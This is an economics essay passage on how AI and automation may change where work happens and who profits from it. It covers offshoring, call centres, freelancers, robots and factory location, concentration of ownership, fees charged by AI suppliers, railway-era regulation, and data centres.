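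Duranton and Puga don't measure ρ, so they can't show directly that cheaper remote management caused the change, but other facts fit their account. The share of American manufacturing workers employed by firms with several locations rose from 51% in 1939 to 73% in 1987, and German cities specialised by function in the same way between 1976 and 2002. Puga's *The changing distribution of firms and workers across cities* (2017) cites research suggesting that better ways of managing mattered even more than cheap travel and phone calls. Carbon copies, photocopiers and e-mail let a head office send the same instructions to many places at once. AI agents are a similar tool, but they can also answer questions about the instructions.

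As firms split work between places, small cities gained factories and lost managers. In 1999, the least densely populated places, with a quarter of all American jobs, had 30% of manufacturing jobs. The densest places, also with a quarter of all jobs, had 19%.

### When a task is worth sending away

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg apply the same reasoning to individual tasks. Their coordination cost works like the iceberg cost of shipping. It is the number of hours a firm must pay for abroad to get what one hour produces at home. A firm offshores a task if that number is less than the ratio of home wages to foreign wages.

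In the example below, a home worker costs the chair maker $30 an hour and a remote worker $6, so the wage ratio is 5. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Remote wage | Directing and checking | Total | Total divided by remote wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about orders | $6 | $4 | $10 | 1.7 |
| Changing the website's code | $6 | $16 | $22 | 3.7 |
| Designing a new chair | $6 | $34 | $40 | 6.7 |

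The firm sends support and coding abroad and keeps design at home.

Cheaper coordination can help home workers even as some of their tasks move abroad. The firm saves on all the tasks it already does abroad, so it may expand and hire more people at home. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's simplest case, a small economy that takes world prices as given, this raises the wages of the workers whose tasks are moving. The effect is small if few tasks are abroad to begin with, and in large economies other effects can outweigh it.

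AI can make it more worthwhile to use a remote worker, by making the worker easier to direct, or it can do the worker's job itself. Suppose it halves the cost of directing and checking remote work, and can also do each task at the prices below, which include the time someone at home spends checking the AI's work. Design stays expensive because people still have to build chairs and sit in them to find out which designs fail.

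| Task | Home worker | Remote worker | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about orders | $30 | $8 | $3 |
| Changing the website's code | $30 | $14 | $12 |
| Designing a new chair | $30 | $23 | $60 |

Suppose a firm needs 10,000 hours of support, 3,000 of coding and 1,000 of design a year. Before AI, remote workers did the support and coding, 13,000 hours in all. If AI only made remote workers easier to direct, they would also get the design work, for a total of 14,000 hours. If AI also did the support and coding itself, they would be left with the 1,000 hours of design.

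The condition for a task to go to a remote worker is therefore

coordination cost × remote wage < home wage and < cost of AI doing the task

Once AI is cheaper than the home worker, the remote worker has to undercut the software rather than the home wage, however rich the client's country is. This is nearly impossible for the support work above. Directing and checking alone cost $2 an hour, so a remote worker competing with a $3 program could earn at most $1 an hour.

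The tasks AI takes over are also likely to be the ones firms have already sent abroad. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg cite research suggesting that routine tasks are easier to offshore because their instructions leave less room for misunderstanding. Clear instructions also make a task easier to give to a program. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that the prevalence of remote work explains 43% of the variation in generative AI adoption between industries, but only 11% between firms. This is probably partly because work that people can do from home is digital and so within AI's reach.

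### Call centres and online freelancers

Call centres are the clearest test, because the task is easy to hand over and the service is delivered by phone. AMRO, a research body for East and Southeast Asian economies, estimates that the Philippine outsourcing industry had 1.8 million workers and $38 billion of revenue in 2024, or 8.2% of gross domestic product. About 70% of the work comes from North America, according to Hiru News.

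Even if AI can do only part of a job, it can remove the reason to send the rest abroad. Suppose a company buys 100,000 hours of phone support a year, at $10 an hour abroad instead of $30 at home. It saves $2 million, which more than covers the $500,000 a year that running a foreign office might cost. Then software takes over 80% of the work and makes the remaining foreign staff easier to direct, so that they cost $8 an hour. The saving on the remaining 20,000 hours is $440,000, less than the cost of the office, so the company would do better to close it and handle the difficult calls at home. Specialised outsourcing firms can delay this by sharing one office among many clients, so small in-house offices are likely to close first.

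So far the industry hasn't shrunk. Hiru News reports nearly 2 million workers, slightly more than AMRO's figure for 2024, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs. Firms may be offering more support now that it costs less. Live translation also lets Filipino staff serve customers in more languages, as in the retail experiments described earlier.

Online freelancers have felt the effect sooner, since their clients can stop ordering. Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, studied 2022–2024 data from a large platform where 91% of transactions cross a border. They had a language model rate how well AI could perform each of more than 2,700 skills, then compared high- and low-rated skills before and after ChatGPT's release. For skills with an average rating, contracts going to developing countries fell by 34%, while there was no detectable effect on those going to developed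 countries.

That 34% seems to compare the average skill with an imaginary one that AI can't do at all. The gap between real skills is smaller. By their estimates, a skill rated 9 out of 10, such as web development, lost about 22% of its contracts relative to a skill rated 5. The slides also give two figures for the fall in the value of contracts, 43% and 53%. The 43% is consistent with their regression, and the 53% looks like the same estimate before conversion into a percentage.

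Freelancers who stayed on the platform had 37% fewer contracts, but each was worth 41% more, so their total earnings didn't change significantly. This is what we would expect if AI took the simple jobs and left the complicated ones. But the number of active workers fell by 35%, and the top 1% of freelancers took a larger share of the work.

Freelancers who use AI don't necessarily keep its benefits, either. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of those expected it to shrink their market. Clients who know that a job now takes one hour instead of five want to pay for one hour.

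### Software services

Software work is harder to automate than phone calls, and India has more to lose from automation. Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* reports that India's technology industry expects more than $315 billion in revenue and about six million workers in the 2026 financial year. *AI could keep poor countries poor* gives $283 billion and 5.8 million for the year before. If the two sources count the same firms, revenue grew by about 11% and employment by about 3%.

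*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* compares Indian engineering research firms with firms that are more exposed because AI can do their work. The more exposed firms cut annual net hiring from 8.3% of staff to 3.1%, while the engineering research firms stayed near 7.7%. The difference is statistically significant only in the part of the sample with better data. The more exposed firms are still growing, but much more slowly, so the first people to lose out are graduates they would have hired.

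A slowdown in India could mean that Western firms are replacing remote programmers with AI, or that they need fewer programmers everywhere. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, can partly separate these explanations. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that used GitHub, where programmers store and share code. When GitHub launched its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for companies in January 2023, firms tended to adopt it at their next scheduled contract review. Those dates were set before Copilot existed, so firms with early reviews are a fair comparison for firms with late ones.

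Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of technical staff fell by 29% within a year. It fell by about 40% for junior software engineers and didn't change detectably for experienced ones. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding work is easier to specify, delegate and check separately. Work with these qualities is also easier to send to another country.

They found no sign that Copilot moved hiring towards India. Reaching a contract review lowered hiring in India by an estimated 6%, compared with 3% in the firms' home countries. But the Indian estimate is so imprecise that the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to a 36% rise. At most, we can conclude that easier coordination didn't cause a large rush to India. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a finding that its product reduces hiring is unflattering to the company. Copilot in those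 years mostly suggested code as a programmer typed, and agents that finish whole tasks could replace more of the work.

A model by Ide and Talamas, in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, predicts that AI's effect on how countries divide work will reverse as AI improves. In the model, the most knowledgeable people solve difficult problems and everyone else does routine work. Rich countries specialise in problem-solving. As IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* explains, basic AI acts as extra routine workers, so the best workers in poorer countries can move up to problem-solving, and those countries might export it. Advanced AI acts as extra problem-solvers. Because data centres are mostly in rich countries, those countries would specialise further in problem-solving and demand more routine work from abroad.

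Demand for routine remote work has fallen so far, which doesn't fit the second prediction. One reason may be that an AI able to solve hard problems can usually do the routine parts too, at little extra cost. The shift to fewer but more valuable freelance contracts looks more like the model's first case.

Cheaper coordination could also move work between poor countries. India and the Philippines became outsourcing centres partly because so many people there speak English. IMA India, a business information firm, argues that AI is eroding this advantage. If translation software lets call centres in Laos or Ethiopia serve customers in Texas, low-wage workers as a whole could gain even as those in Manila lose.

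### Sewing, and factories without workers

Sewing differs from phone support because robots have trouble handling soft cloth and because the finished clothes have to be shipped. Suppose a jacket takes an hour to sew. A worker in Bangladesh costs $1, directing and checking the factory costs another $1, and freight, tariffs and delay add $3, so the sewing costs the American buyer $5 in all, compared with $20 for an American worker.

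If a sewing robot in the United States could do the job for $4, the work would leave Bangladesh, even though the robot costs four times as much as a Bangladeshi worker and a factory there wouldn't buy it. Cheaper transport would help protect Bangladeshi workers. If better logistics and customs software cut the $3 to $1.50, the Bangladeshi jacket would cost $3.50 instead of $5, less than the $4 for the robot. The comparison leaves out the cloth, which an American factory might have to import from Asia.

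*AI could keep poor countries poor* argues that Bangladesh may lose its factory jobs before wages and education have risen enough for workers to move into services. In countries that industrialised earlier, factory jobs disappeared only after that rise. The service exports that would have come next for Bangladesh are also at risk.

Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, make the broadest prediction about robots. They expect "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls machines able to do physical work, to change where factories are built. They rate robots from 0 to 1 on four abilities:

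- **Dexterity** is the share of an industry's handling tasks, weighted by value, that robots can do.
- **Generalisation** is the chance that a robot succeeds at a new version of a task after a few demonstrations.
- **Reliability** is the chance that it works a whole shift without human help.
- **Touch and vision** is the share of delicate handling and inspection it can do by combining the two senses.

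The table gives their estimates for three industries, first of the present level and then of the level at which they expect factories to start moving.

| Industry | Dexterity | Generalisation | Reliability | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics assembly | 0.70 → 0.92 | 0.30 → 0.70 | 0.99 → 0.995 | 5–8 years |
| Aircraft | 0.45 → 0.80 | 0.15 → 0.75 | 0.997 → 0.999 | 10–15 years |
| Fresh food processing | 0.40 → over 0.90 | 0.25 → 0.60 | 0.97, needs to rise | 8–18 years |

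Food processing also needs touch and vision to rise from 0.20 to 0.70. For this industry, Fang and colleagues require dexterity multiplied by reliability to exceed 0.90 but set no separate target for reliability. They consider a reliability of 0.97 too low for robots to work unsupervised where hygiene is critical. The paper opens with Bangladesh's garment industry but gives no thresholds for it.

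Thresholds matter because a factory that still needs people for 30% of its tasks has to be near workers, while one that needs only a small crew could be anywhere. At a dexterity of 0.92, only about 6 of the 75 steps in assembling a phone would need a person. Reliability has a similar effect. If each of 50 stations on a line works 99% of the time, the whole line completes only 61% of its cycles without a failure, so someone has to stand by. If each station works 99.9% of the time, the line completes 95%.

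How well robots generalise affects how large a factory needs to be. If it costs $100,000 to set up a line for a new chair and each chair earns $50, the factory has to sell 2,000 chairs to recover the cost. If robots learn the new design from a few demonstrations and the set-up costs $5,000, it needs to sell only 100. Once the number of chairs it needs to sell is below what one city buys, each city can have its own factory.

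Fang and colleagues therefore expect factories to leave low-wage countries and settle near their customers. Later, when factories need no people, they expect production to move to places with cheap energy and dry air, because humidity corrodes joints and sensors. Their examples include the area around Denver, the Atacama region and inland Australia.

The paper is theoretical and leaves testing to future work. Its thresholds are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and its authors all list a robotics company as an affiliation. More importantly, its formula for choosing a site includes labour, freight, land, energy, customers and regulation but omits nearby suppliers, which keep factories together in Krugman and Venables's model. The paper also assumes that production will spread out suddenly, but a gradual change seems more likely because industries, and factories within them, would reach their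 thresholds at different times. Even so, the direction of the argument is sound for goods that are expensive to ship, because if robots cost the same everywhere, a low-wage country can no longer make up for its distance with lower wages.

### Expensive cities, large cities and the rest

In rich countries, software has already replaced workers in some places more than in others. Jan Eeckhout, Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro studied information technology (IT) spending at over 200,000 American workplaces in 2015. *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports that firms in expensive cities spent more on IT per worker. Routine office jobs, such as bookkeeping and data entry, also declined faster there. A computer costs about the same in New York as in a small town, but a bookkeeper in New York needs a salary that covers New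 York rents.

Hedtrich and his coauthors estimate that the 65% fall in IT prices between 1990 and 2015 explains about 30% of the gap between expensive and cheap cities in how fast routine office jobs declined. Scientists and engineers gained because computers made them more useful instead of replacing them. Hedtrich expects AI's effects to be particularly strong in expensive cities too.

On the freelance platform, the workers who lost contracts were in developing countries, although by this logic AI should replace a clerk in Manhattan long before one in Manila. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Most office work that was easy to send away had already left Manhattan, and the clerks who remain do things that are harder to explain to a distant worker or a program.

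Forecasts for cities disagree because they treat exposure to AI differently. Oxford Economics' *AI will deepen regional inequality* (2026) forecasts that major cities will gain the most, since they have the professional services and skilled workers that can use AI, while industrial and rural areas lack both. It treats exposure as an opportunity, but the research on freelancers and bookkeepers suggests that it is often a threat. A city with many lawyers could become richer because each lawyer does more, or lose jobs because clients need fewer lawyers.

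Rodríguez-Pose and You (2026), in *AI and robotics as drivers of China's urban innovation*, are more hopeful about smaller places. They found that AI and robotics increased innovation in 270 Chinese cities from 2009 to 2019, especially in cities at or below the technological frontier. But their data end before generative AI arrived, and more innovation doesn't always mean more jobs or higher incomes.

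Duranton and Puga's formula also suggests how AI could affect mid-sized cities. The chair maker moved its head office to the large city for cheaper lawyers, accountants and advertising. If AI made those services equally cheap in every town, the 20% saving would disappear, and keeping the head office apart from the factory would pay only if ρ were below 1.13, rather than 1.41. AI would also lower ρ by making a distant factory easier to manage. If ρ fell from 1.3 to 1.15, the head office should move back to the furniture town, but if it fell to 1.1, the office should stay in the large city.

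The result depends on which of the two costs AI lowers more, and nobody has measured either. Research that Duranton and Puga cite found that a large and varied supply of business services attracts head offices more than the presence of other head offices does, so smaller cities would benefit if AI could replace those services. But a program that drafts a contract doesn't replace a lawyer who knows the other side's lawyer, and large cities will keep an advantage as long as firms pay for such contacts.

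## Economic power: when activity spreads but ownership and control do not

Most studies of railways, containers and trucks measure activity, such as jobs, population or freight. But a region can gain activity while owners and managers elsewhere take the profits and make the decisions. AI could have different effects on where production happens, where the income goes and who decides. Economic power, the ability of an owner or decision-maker to set terms for others, is about who decides.

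### A busy town that earns less

In a hypothetical town at a highway junction, a local family owns the warehouse and a trucking firm, and employs drivers and warehouse staff who live nearby. Then a logistics company from another state buys the business, leases driverless trucks, installs robots and fills the warehouse with orders from its own online platform. Cheaper trucking doubles the number of loads.

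| Per year | Local owner | Outside owner |
|---|---|---|
| Loads handled | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Total paid by customers | $20 million | $30 million |
| Wages paid in the town | $12 million | $7 million |
| Profit and property tax received in the town | $3 million | $1 million |
| Paid to owners and suppliers elsewhere | $5 million | $22 million |

Customers pay a quarter less per load, but the income received in the town falls from $15 million to $8 million. The town's GDP might still rise, because GDP counts profits where the work happens, even if the owners live elsewhere. The profits of foreign multinationals inflate Ireland's GDP in this way, so the country's statistics office publishes a second measure of national income.

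When a family sells its only warehouse to a company with warehouses in several towns, control over the freight moves too. The family had nowhere else to send the loads, but the new owner can route them through another town by changing a setting, and can use that as leverage when the first town sets its property tax.

When Japanese manufacturers moved assembly to China, they kept design and ownership at home, so Japan lost factory work but kept much of the profit, and most decisions were still made there.

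People who expect AI to concentrate economic power usually rely on three premises: that lower transport and coordination costs let one firm serve a larger market, that AI lets a head office use knowledge that only local people used to have, and that a few firms sell the AI that everyone else needs.

### Larger markets and larger firms

A firm that can serve more places spreads the cost of its software, brand and management over more customers. This can concentrate sales in fewer firms, as happened in American retail. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites research showing that single-shop firms' share of retail sales and jobs fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of the rise in national concentration since 1990 came from chains opening in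 more local markets.

A rising national share doesn't necessarily give a firm power over shoppers. Suppose 100 towns each have one independent furniture shop, all equally large. Any four shops together have 4% of national sales, yet each shop is a local monopoly. Then five equally large chains replace them, each with a shop in every town. The four largest firms now have 80% of sales, but shoppers can choose between five shops instead of one. Chair makers lose out, because they now have five possible buyers instead of 100.

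Ownership can also concentrate without any change in where people work. A private-equity fund that owns one firm in an industry often buys smaller ones to add to it. Such purchases, which include optometrists and car washes, rose from 43% of private-equity buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. The optometrist still sees patients on the same street, but the fund now takes the profit and chooses the suppliers.

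A very large market doesn't always produce a dominant firm. The transatlantic telegraph widened the market for cotton merchants without making the trade less competitive. A larger market is most likely to produce a dominant firm where firms have large fixed costs and can add customers cheaply, as with online platforms or driving software.

### When head office knows what the shopkeeper knows

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. The same problem limits how much a company's head office can decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens if AI removes that limit.

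Their model has a head office and two local managers, of furniture shops, for example. Each manager puts in effort that a contract can't specify, such as learning local tastes. Afterwards the three bargain over the proceeds, and each one's share depends partly on what they could earn without the others. Ownership matters because a manager who owns the shop can leave the head office and keep trading, so the effort earns money with or without a deal.

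Two numbers decide who should own the shops:

- **α (alpha)** is the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that the manager could get without head office, from 0 to 1.
- **λ (lambda)** is how many times more valuable that effort becomes when head office runs both shops together instead of one.

The bargaining rule, called the Shapley value, gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. In half of those orders a manager joins before head office, and so can count only on working alone. In a sixth of them the manager joins after head office but before the other manager. In the remaining third the manager joins last, and who owns the shops makes no difference. Comparing the first two cases, a manager's incentive is

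- α ÷ 2 + 1 ÷ 6 if the manager owns the shop
- λ ÷ 6 if head office owns both shops.

Head-office ownership therefore gives managers a stronger incentive if λ > 1 + 3α. Head office's incentive is never weaker when it owns the shops, so above this threshold central ownership is more efficient overall. Coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60% if α is 0.2, and by more than 150% if α is 0.5.

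Hayek's objection applies when only the manager knows the local market and can't pass that knowledge on. Owning the shop then gives head office no bargaining strength, because it couldn't run the shop well if the manager left, so local ownership is always better. AI changes this if software can learn what the manager knows from sales records, customer messages and cameras. Head office can then acquire the knowledge along with the shop, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

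Head office also needs the capacity to use what it learns. If there are N shops and it can process information from only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)]

With 100 shops and α = 0.2, a head office that can follow 20 shops needs a λ of about 6. If AI lets it follow all 100, a λ of 1.2 is enough.

Companies centralised decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its shops by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where central managers chose what each shop would stock. Bentonville is a small city, so control can concentrate in one company without concentrating in the largest cities.

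Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep decisions local. AI may handle rare situations badly because it has few examples to learn from. Some decisions depend on touch or on reading a face. Laws may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may prefer a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to cover a shrinking part of the economy, but concede that local decisions may work better during turbulent periods.

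A more serious objection is that knowledge can also spread outwards. An independent furniture shop can now buy forecasting, design advice and bookkeeping that only a chain could once afford. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can favour local ownership, except where the gains from coordination are large. Two warehouses that share trucks and stock gain a lot from a single plan, while two hairdressers in different towns gain almost nothing. So AI will probably centralise logistics much more than personal services.

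The evidence on firm size is suggestive. Firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff, but successful firms may also have more money to invest. Most of this evidence also predates today's AI. The model assumes that the parties choose the most efficient form of ownership, but a real chain might centralise because a manager whose knowledge is in the company's computer is easier to replace, and so easier to underpay.

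### Paying for AI made elsewhere

A town or country that uses AI from outside also has to pay for it. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier can charge each firm a fee for access to the AI and a usage fee for each unit produced, and both fees leave the country.

To see how the fees work, suppose a chair costs $100 to make without AI. With AI, the skilled labour still needed costs $60 a chair. Each firm makes one design and has other fixed costs of $100,000 a year. The substitution elasticity, σ, is 4, so firms add a third to their cost per chair when they set prices. A firm will keep using AI as long as

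usage fee ≤ $100 × [$100,000 ÷ ($100,000 + access fee)]^(1/(σ−1)) − $60

Without an access fee, the supplier can charge up to $40 a chair. The table compares this case with a government cap on the usage fee and with a competitive market in which the fee falls to $5. It assumes wages and total spending on chairs stay the same.

| | $40 usage fee | Usage fee capped at $20 | Competitive $5 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
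| Highest access fee per firm | None | About $95,000 | None |
| Price of a chair | $133 | $107 | $87 |
| Number of designs on sale (first case = 100) | 100 | 51 | 100 |
| Share of chair spending that goes abroad | 30% | 31% | 6% |

The cap makes chairs cheaper, but the supplier can now charge each firm a large access fee, so only about half as many firms can cover their fixed costs. In the model, the smaller choice of chairs exactly cancels the benefit of the lower price, and the supplier collects slightly more than before. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both fees together.

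Workers can lose through both lower wages and higher prices. When AI replaces less-skilled workers in chair making, they crowd into other local jobs and push down wages there. If the AI supplier later raises its fees, prices rise too, but the old jobs don't come back, because a firm either uses the AI or doesn't. The lower wages do limit the supplier's fees a little by making the old way of producing chairs cheaper. If the cost of the old method fell from $100 to $90, the highest possible usage fee would fall from $40 to $30.

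All this depends on there being few suppliers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers, so its maker can't charge for each use. Athey and Scott Morton expect open models and fast followers to limit prices, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that it is hard to stop others from catching up. But a firm with a free model still needs chips, data and a way to reach customers, and a monopolist in any of these could collect the fees instead.

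Driverless trucks may be an early example of pricing near the most customers will pay, since Aurora's full-service price is about what shippers already pay for a truck with a driver. The company is losing money, though, so the price reflects high costs as well as a lack of rivals.

The AI supplier's nationality matters less than where its profits go. If its shareholders, staff and tax authority were all in the country using the AI, its fees would raise inequality there but not reduce national income.

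### Railways, shipping lines and the towns they served

Railways had similar power over American towns in the nineteenth century. In the Wabash case, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1886, a railway had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Peoria was a larger town where many railways competed for freight, and railways commonly charged less where shippers had a choice. They also gave large customers such as Standard Oil secret discounts that smaller rivals couldn't match.

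The Supreme Court ruled that Illinois had no authority over journeys that crossed state lines. Congress responded in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Act, which made railways publish their rates and banned secret discounts. It also banned charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line in the same direction, if conditions were similar. A new federal commission was supposed to enforce the law. But in 1897 the Court ruled that the commission couldn't set rates, and that competition at the more distant town could justify a higher rate for the nearer one. Congress gave the commission power to set maximum rates in 1906 and restored the short-trip rule in 1910.

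Trucks later gave many towns an alternative to the railway, and this competition limited the railways' power more than regulation did. But from 1935 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated railways, also regulated trucking and made it hard for new firms to enter. This protected established trucking companies until Congress loosened the rules in 1980.

Shipping lines have power over ports because they can move their traffic elsewhere. In 2000 Maersk moved its regional hub from Singapore to Tanjung Pelepas, a new Malaysian port nearby, where it took a 30% stake in the terminal. Singapore had one of the world's best harbours but still had to offer customers lower charges, and later joint ownership of terminals. The largest lines also share ships and plan routes through alliances, so one decision can move the traffic of several companies.

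Terminal operators, the companies that load and unload ships, have power when importers have no other deep-water port nearby. Their leases often last for decades. Rival ports limit what they can charge, and a port authority that owns the land can choose another operator when the lease ends. Governments have also limited the power of shipping lines. China blocked an alliance between the three largest in 2014, and the European Union let an exemption from its competition rules expire in 2024. Periods with too many ships have probably done as much as governments to hold down freight rates.

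A driverless freight network could have both kinds of power over a small town. Like Gilman, the town might be worth serving for only one network, and that network, like Maersk, could move its hub to another town.

### What a country gains from using AI

The OECD's estimates in *AI meets trade* suggest that for most countries, adopting AI matters more than making it. The central range given earlier, 0.1–0.95 percentage points of extra annual growth in income per person, falls to 0.03–0.4 for OECD countries if adoption is slow and rises to 0.2–1.2 if it is fast. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom of the range, while the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top because their firms adopt AI faster and they do more finance and IT work.

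These gaps would build up slowly. If one country is twice as rich as another and gains 0.95 points a year while the poorer one gains 0.1, it will be 2.18 times as rich after ten years.

OECD economists simulated each country in turn without any AI of its own. The median country gained only about 0.03 points a year, because lost sales cancelled most of the benefit of cheaper imports. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even those that benefit least would gain about 0.7 points a year in labour productivity, instead of about 0.1.

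Poorer countries might also learn from their trading partners. In one scenario, this triples Mexico's gain because of its close trade ties with the United States, but the scenario assumes learning about six times as strong as patent evidence suggests.

The estimates leave out the profits of AI producers and any fall in trade costs. The OECD economists expect competition to pass AI's benefits on to users, whereas Athey and Scott Morton study what happens if competition fails to do so. The difference could be large for a country near the bottom of the range, where a gain of 0.1 percentage points a year comes to about 1% of income after a decade. Excess fees of 0.5% of income would take half of that gain.

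### Could a country fall behind for good?

Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that countries without the most capable AI models could fall behind permanently. Leicht assumes that AI keeps improving quickly, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that AI comes to dominate economic and military competition. Americans who lose their jobs to AI could vote for taxes on the companies that profit from it, but workers in Italy who lose theirs have no vote in the United States, and the Italian government has few American AI profits to tax.

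Foreign customers could also lose access to AI models. Leicht describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic first released its Claude Mythos 5 model only to selected organisations, none of them foreign. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. Such a lead matters most in activities such as cyber-defence and financial trading, where a model has to beat the other side's model. The US government later used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5.

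Leicht is most worried about how governments will respond. A country that protects its own weaker AI makes its firms less competitive, so it has to protect those firms too. Each step makes opening up again more painful. Leicht expects such a country to keep growing, but to lose influence and fall behind other countries in income.

One argument against a permanent periphery is that past gaps have closed. China and India lost most of their share of world industry in the nineteenth century, but China is now the largest manufacturer. That recovery took more than a century, however, so a similar one would probably come too late for most people alive today. Some countries also own things that frontier AI depends on, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, Taiwanese chip factories and South Korean memory. American developers have a commercial reason to sell abroad, and open-weight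 models are a fallback if they don't. Leicht doubts the fallback will last, because rivals would need ever more computing power to keep up.

The OECD estimates point to a moderate widening of income gaps, and Leicht's much larger gap follows only if AI's effects are much greater than the OECD assumes. Even then, calling the gap "permanent" is hard to defend, because the leaders would have to keep their advantage forever. A lag of several decades is a more plausible risk, and it would still do real harm to the countries that fall behind.

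### Data centres are not railway junctions

Many regions hope to join the AI economy by hosting data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Shane Greenstein on Co-Invention and the Geography of AI Innovation* (2024), Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, notes that cities where several railways met attracted a great deal of other business, but he sees little evidence that data centres do the same.

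Merchants and factories settled near transport junctions, where workers had to unload, store and reload cargo. But data pass through a building without anyone handling them, and customers can be hundreds of miles away.

Ashburn, Virginia, near Washington, is the one place in the United States where Greenstein sees data centres clearly attracting each other. It had an early exchange point where internet networks connected, and two major cable routes met there. He isn't sure why the same thing didn't happen in Dallas or Chicago, but suspects land and electricity were the reason. According to *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026), electricity has since become the main constraint on location. Some customers, such as financial firms, still want their computers close by.

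Estimates of how data centres affect local jobs differ widely. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* reports that when a data centre opens in a county, employment there rises by about 3.5% and wages by 5%. In a county with 50,000 jobs, a 3.5% rise would add about 1,750. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* finds a gain of roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, with no change in wages and home prices 2% to 5% higher.

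The Brookings method is more convincing. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places where companies built data centres with places where they announced one but then cancelled it. Counties that attracted data centres had already been growing faster than others, so ordinary counties are a poor comparison, as in the railway studies. The comparison group includes only 52 cancelled projects, though.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, are more positive. They estimate that a roughly 2.7-fold increase in a county's total data-centre revenue raised employment by 3.9% between 1995 and 2020. To get round the same problem, they used distance to major fibre-optic cables and the number of urban college graduates in 1980 to predict where data centres would expand. But places with many graduates in 1980 probably added jobs after 1995 for other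 reasons too. When Alvarez and colleagues compare counties only within the same state, the effect on total employment shrinks to 2.6% and is no longer statistically significant. The estimated gains in income and the number of businesses are more robust.

The local benefits of a data centre depend on its type and location. Bahar and Wright find that the large sites that cloud companies build for themselves also create telecommunications jobs, while sites that rent space to other firms don't. Ma's review of the research finds that benefits are weaker or negligible in rural counties, where land is often cheapest. A rural county can still collect a lot of property tax, but the company that owns the building decides what runs there and earns most of the income.

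### Rules, taxes and ownership

Where a town depends on one network, the most direct remedy is an access rule like those imposed on US railways in 1887. Such a rule could require a freight platform to publish its prices, offer similar customers similar terms, and let warehouses take their records and customer reviews to a rival platform. The railway precedent shows that the regulator needs the power to change prices but shouldn't also decide who may enter the market.

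Competition authorities can address AI fees by blocking mergers between AI suppliers and the platforms that distribute their products, and by checking access fees as well as usage fees. A small country has little influence over a foreign supplier, but Athey and Scott Morton suggest it could bargain with things it controls, such as access to data or its financial system. Leicht proposes a similar bargain, in which a country hosts American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models they run. Pushing prices very low discourages investment in new AI, which depends partly on the hope of profit.

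Taxes could return some of the income to the places where firms do the work or sell the product. In the chair example, the supplier already charges as much as firms will pay, so it would have to absorb a tax on its fees. But companies can move, and Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI will make this easier, because software that does the work of staff can run in any data centre. Tesla and SpaceX have already moved their registration to Texas from Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from taxes on companies registered there. Taxes on land, buildings and sales to local customers are harder to avoid.

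A town can tax a warehouse only so much before the owner moves the freight elsewhere, and cheaper trucking lowers that limit. Suppose using a rival warehouse would add 60 miles to each trip. Yang estimates that an extra mile costs $1.17 before automation and 85 cents after. The town could therefore charge up to about $70 a load before automation, but only about $51 after. Neighbouring towns would do better to agree on a common tax than to undercut each other.

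Local ownership gives residents a share of the profit and some say in decisions. If the warehouse in the first example earns $5 million a year for its outside owner, a 20% stake would bring the town $1 million, as much as it now receives in property tax. But if the owner moves its orders elsewhere, the town loses the jobs and the value of its stake at the same time. National funds that invest in many companies, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention as one way to share AI's profits, would spread that risk but give a single town little control. The town may be safer owning the land beside the junction and leasing it out, as port authorities do, since it could then find another tenant if the first one leaves.
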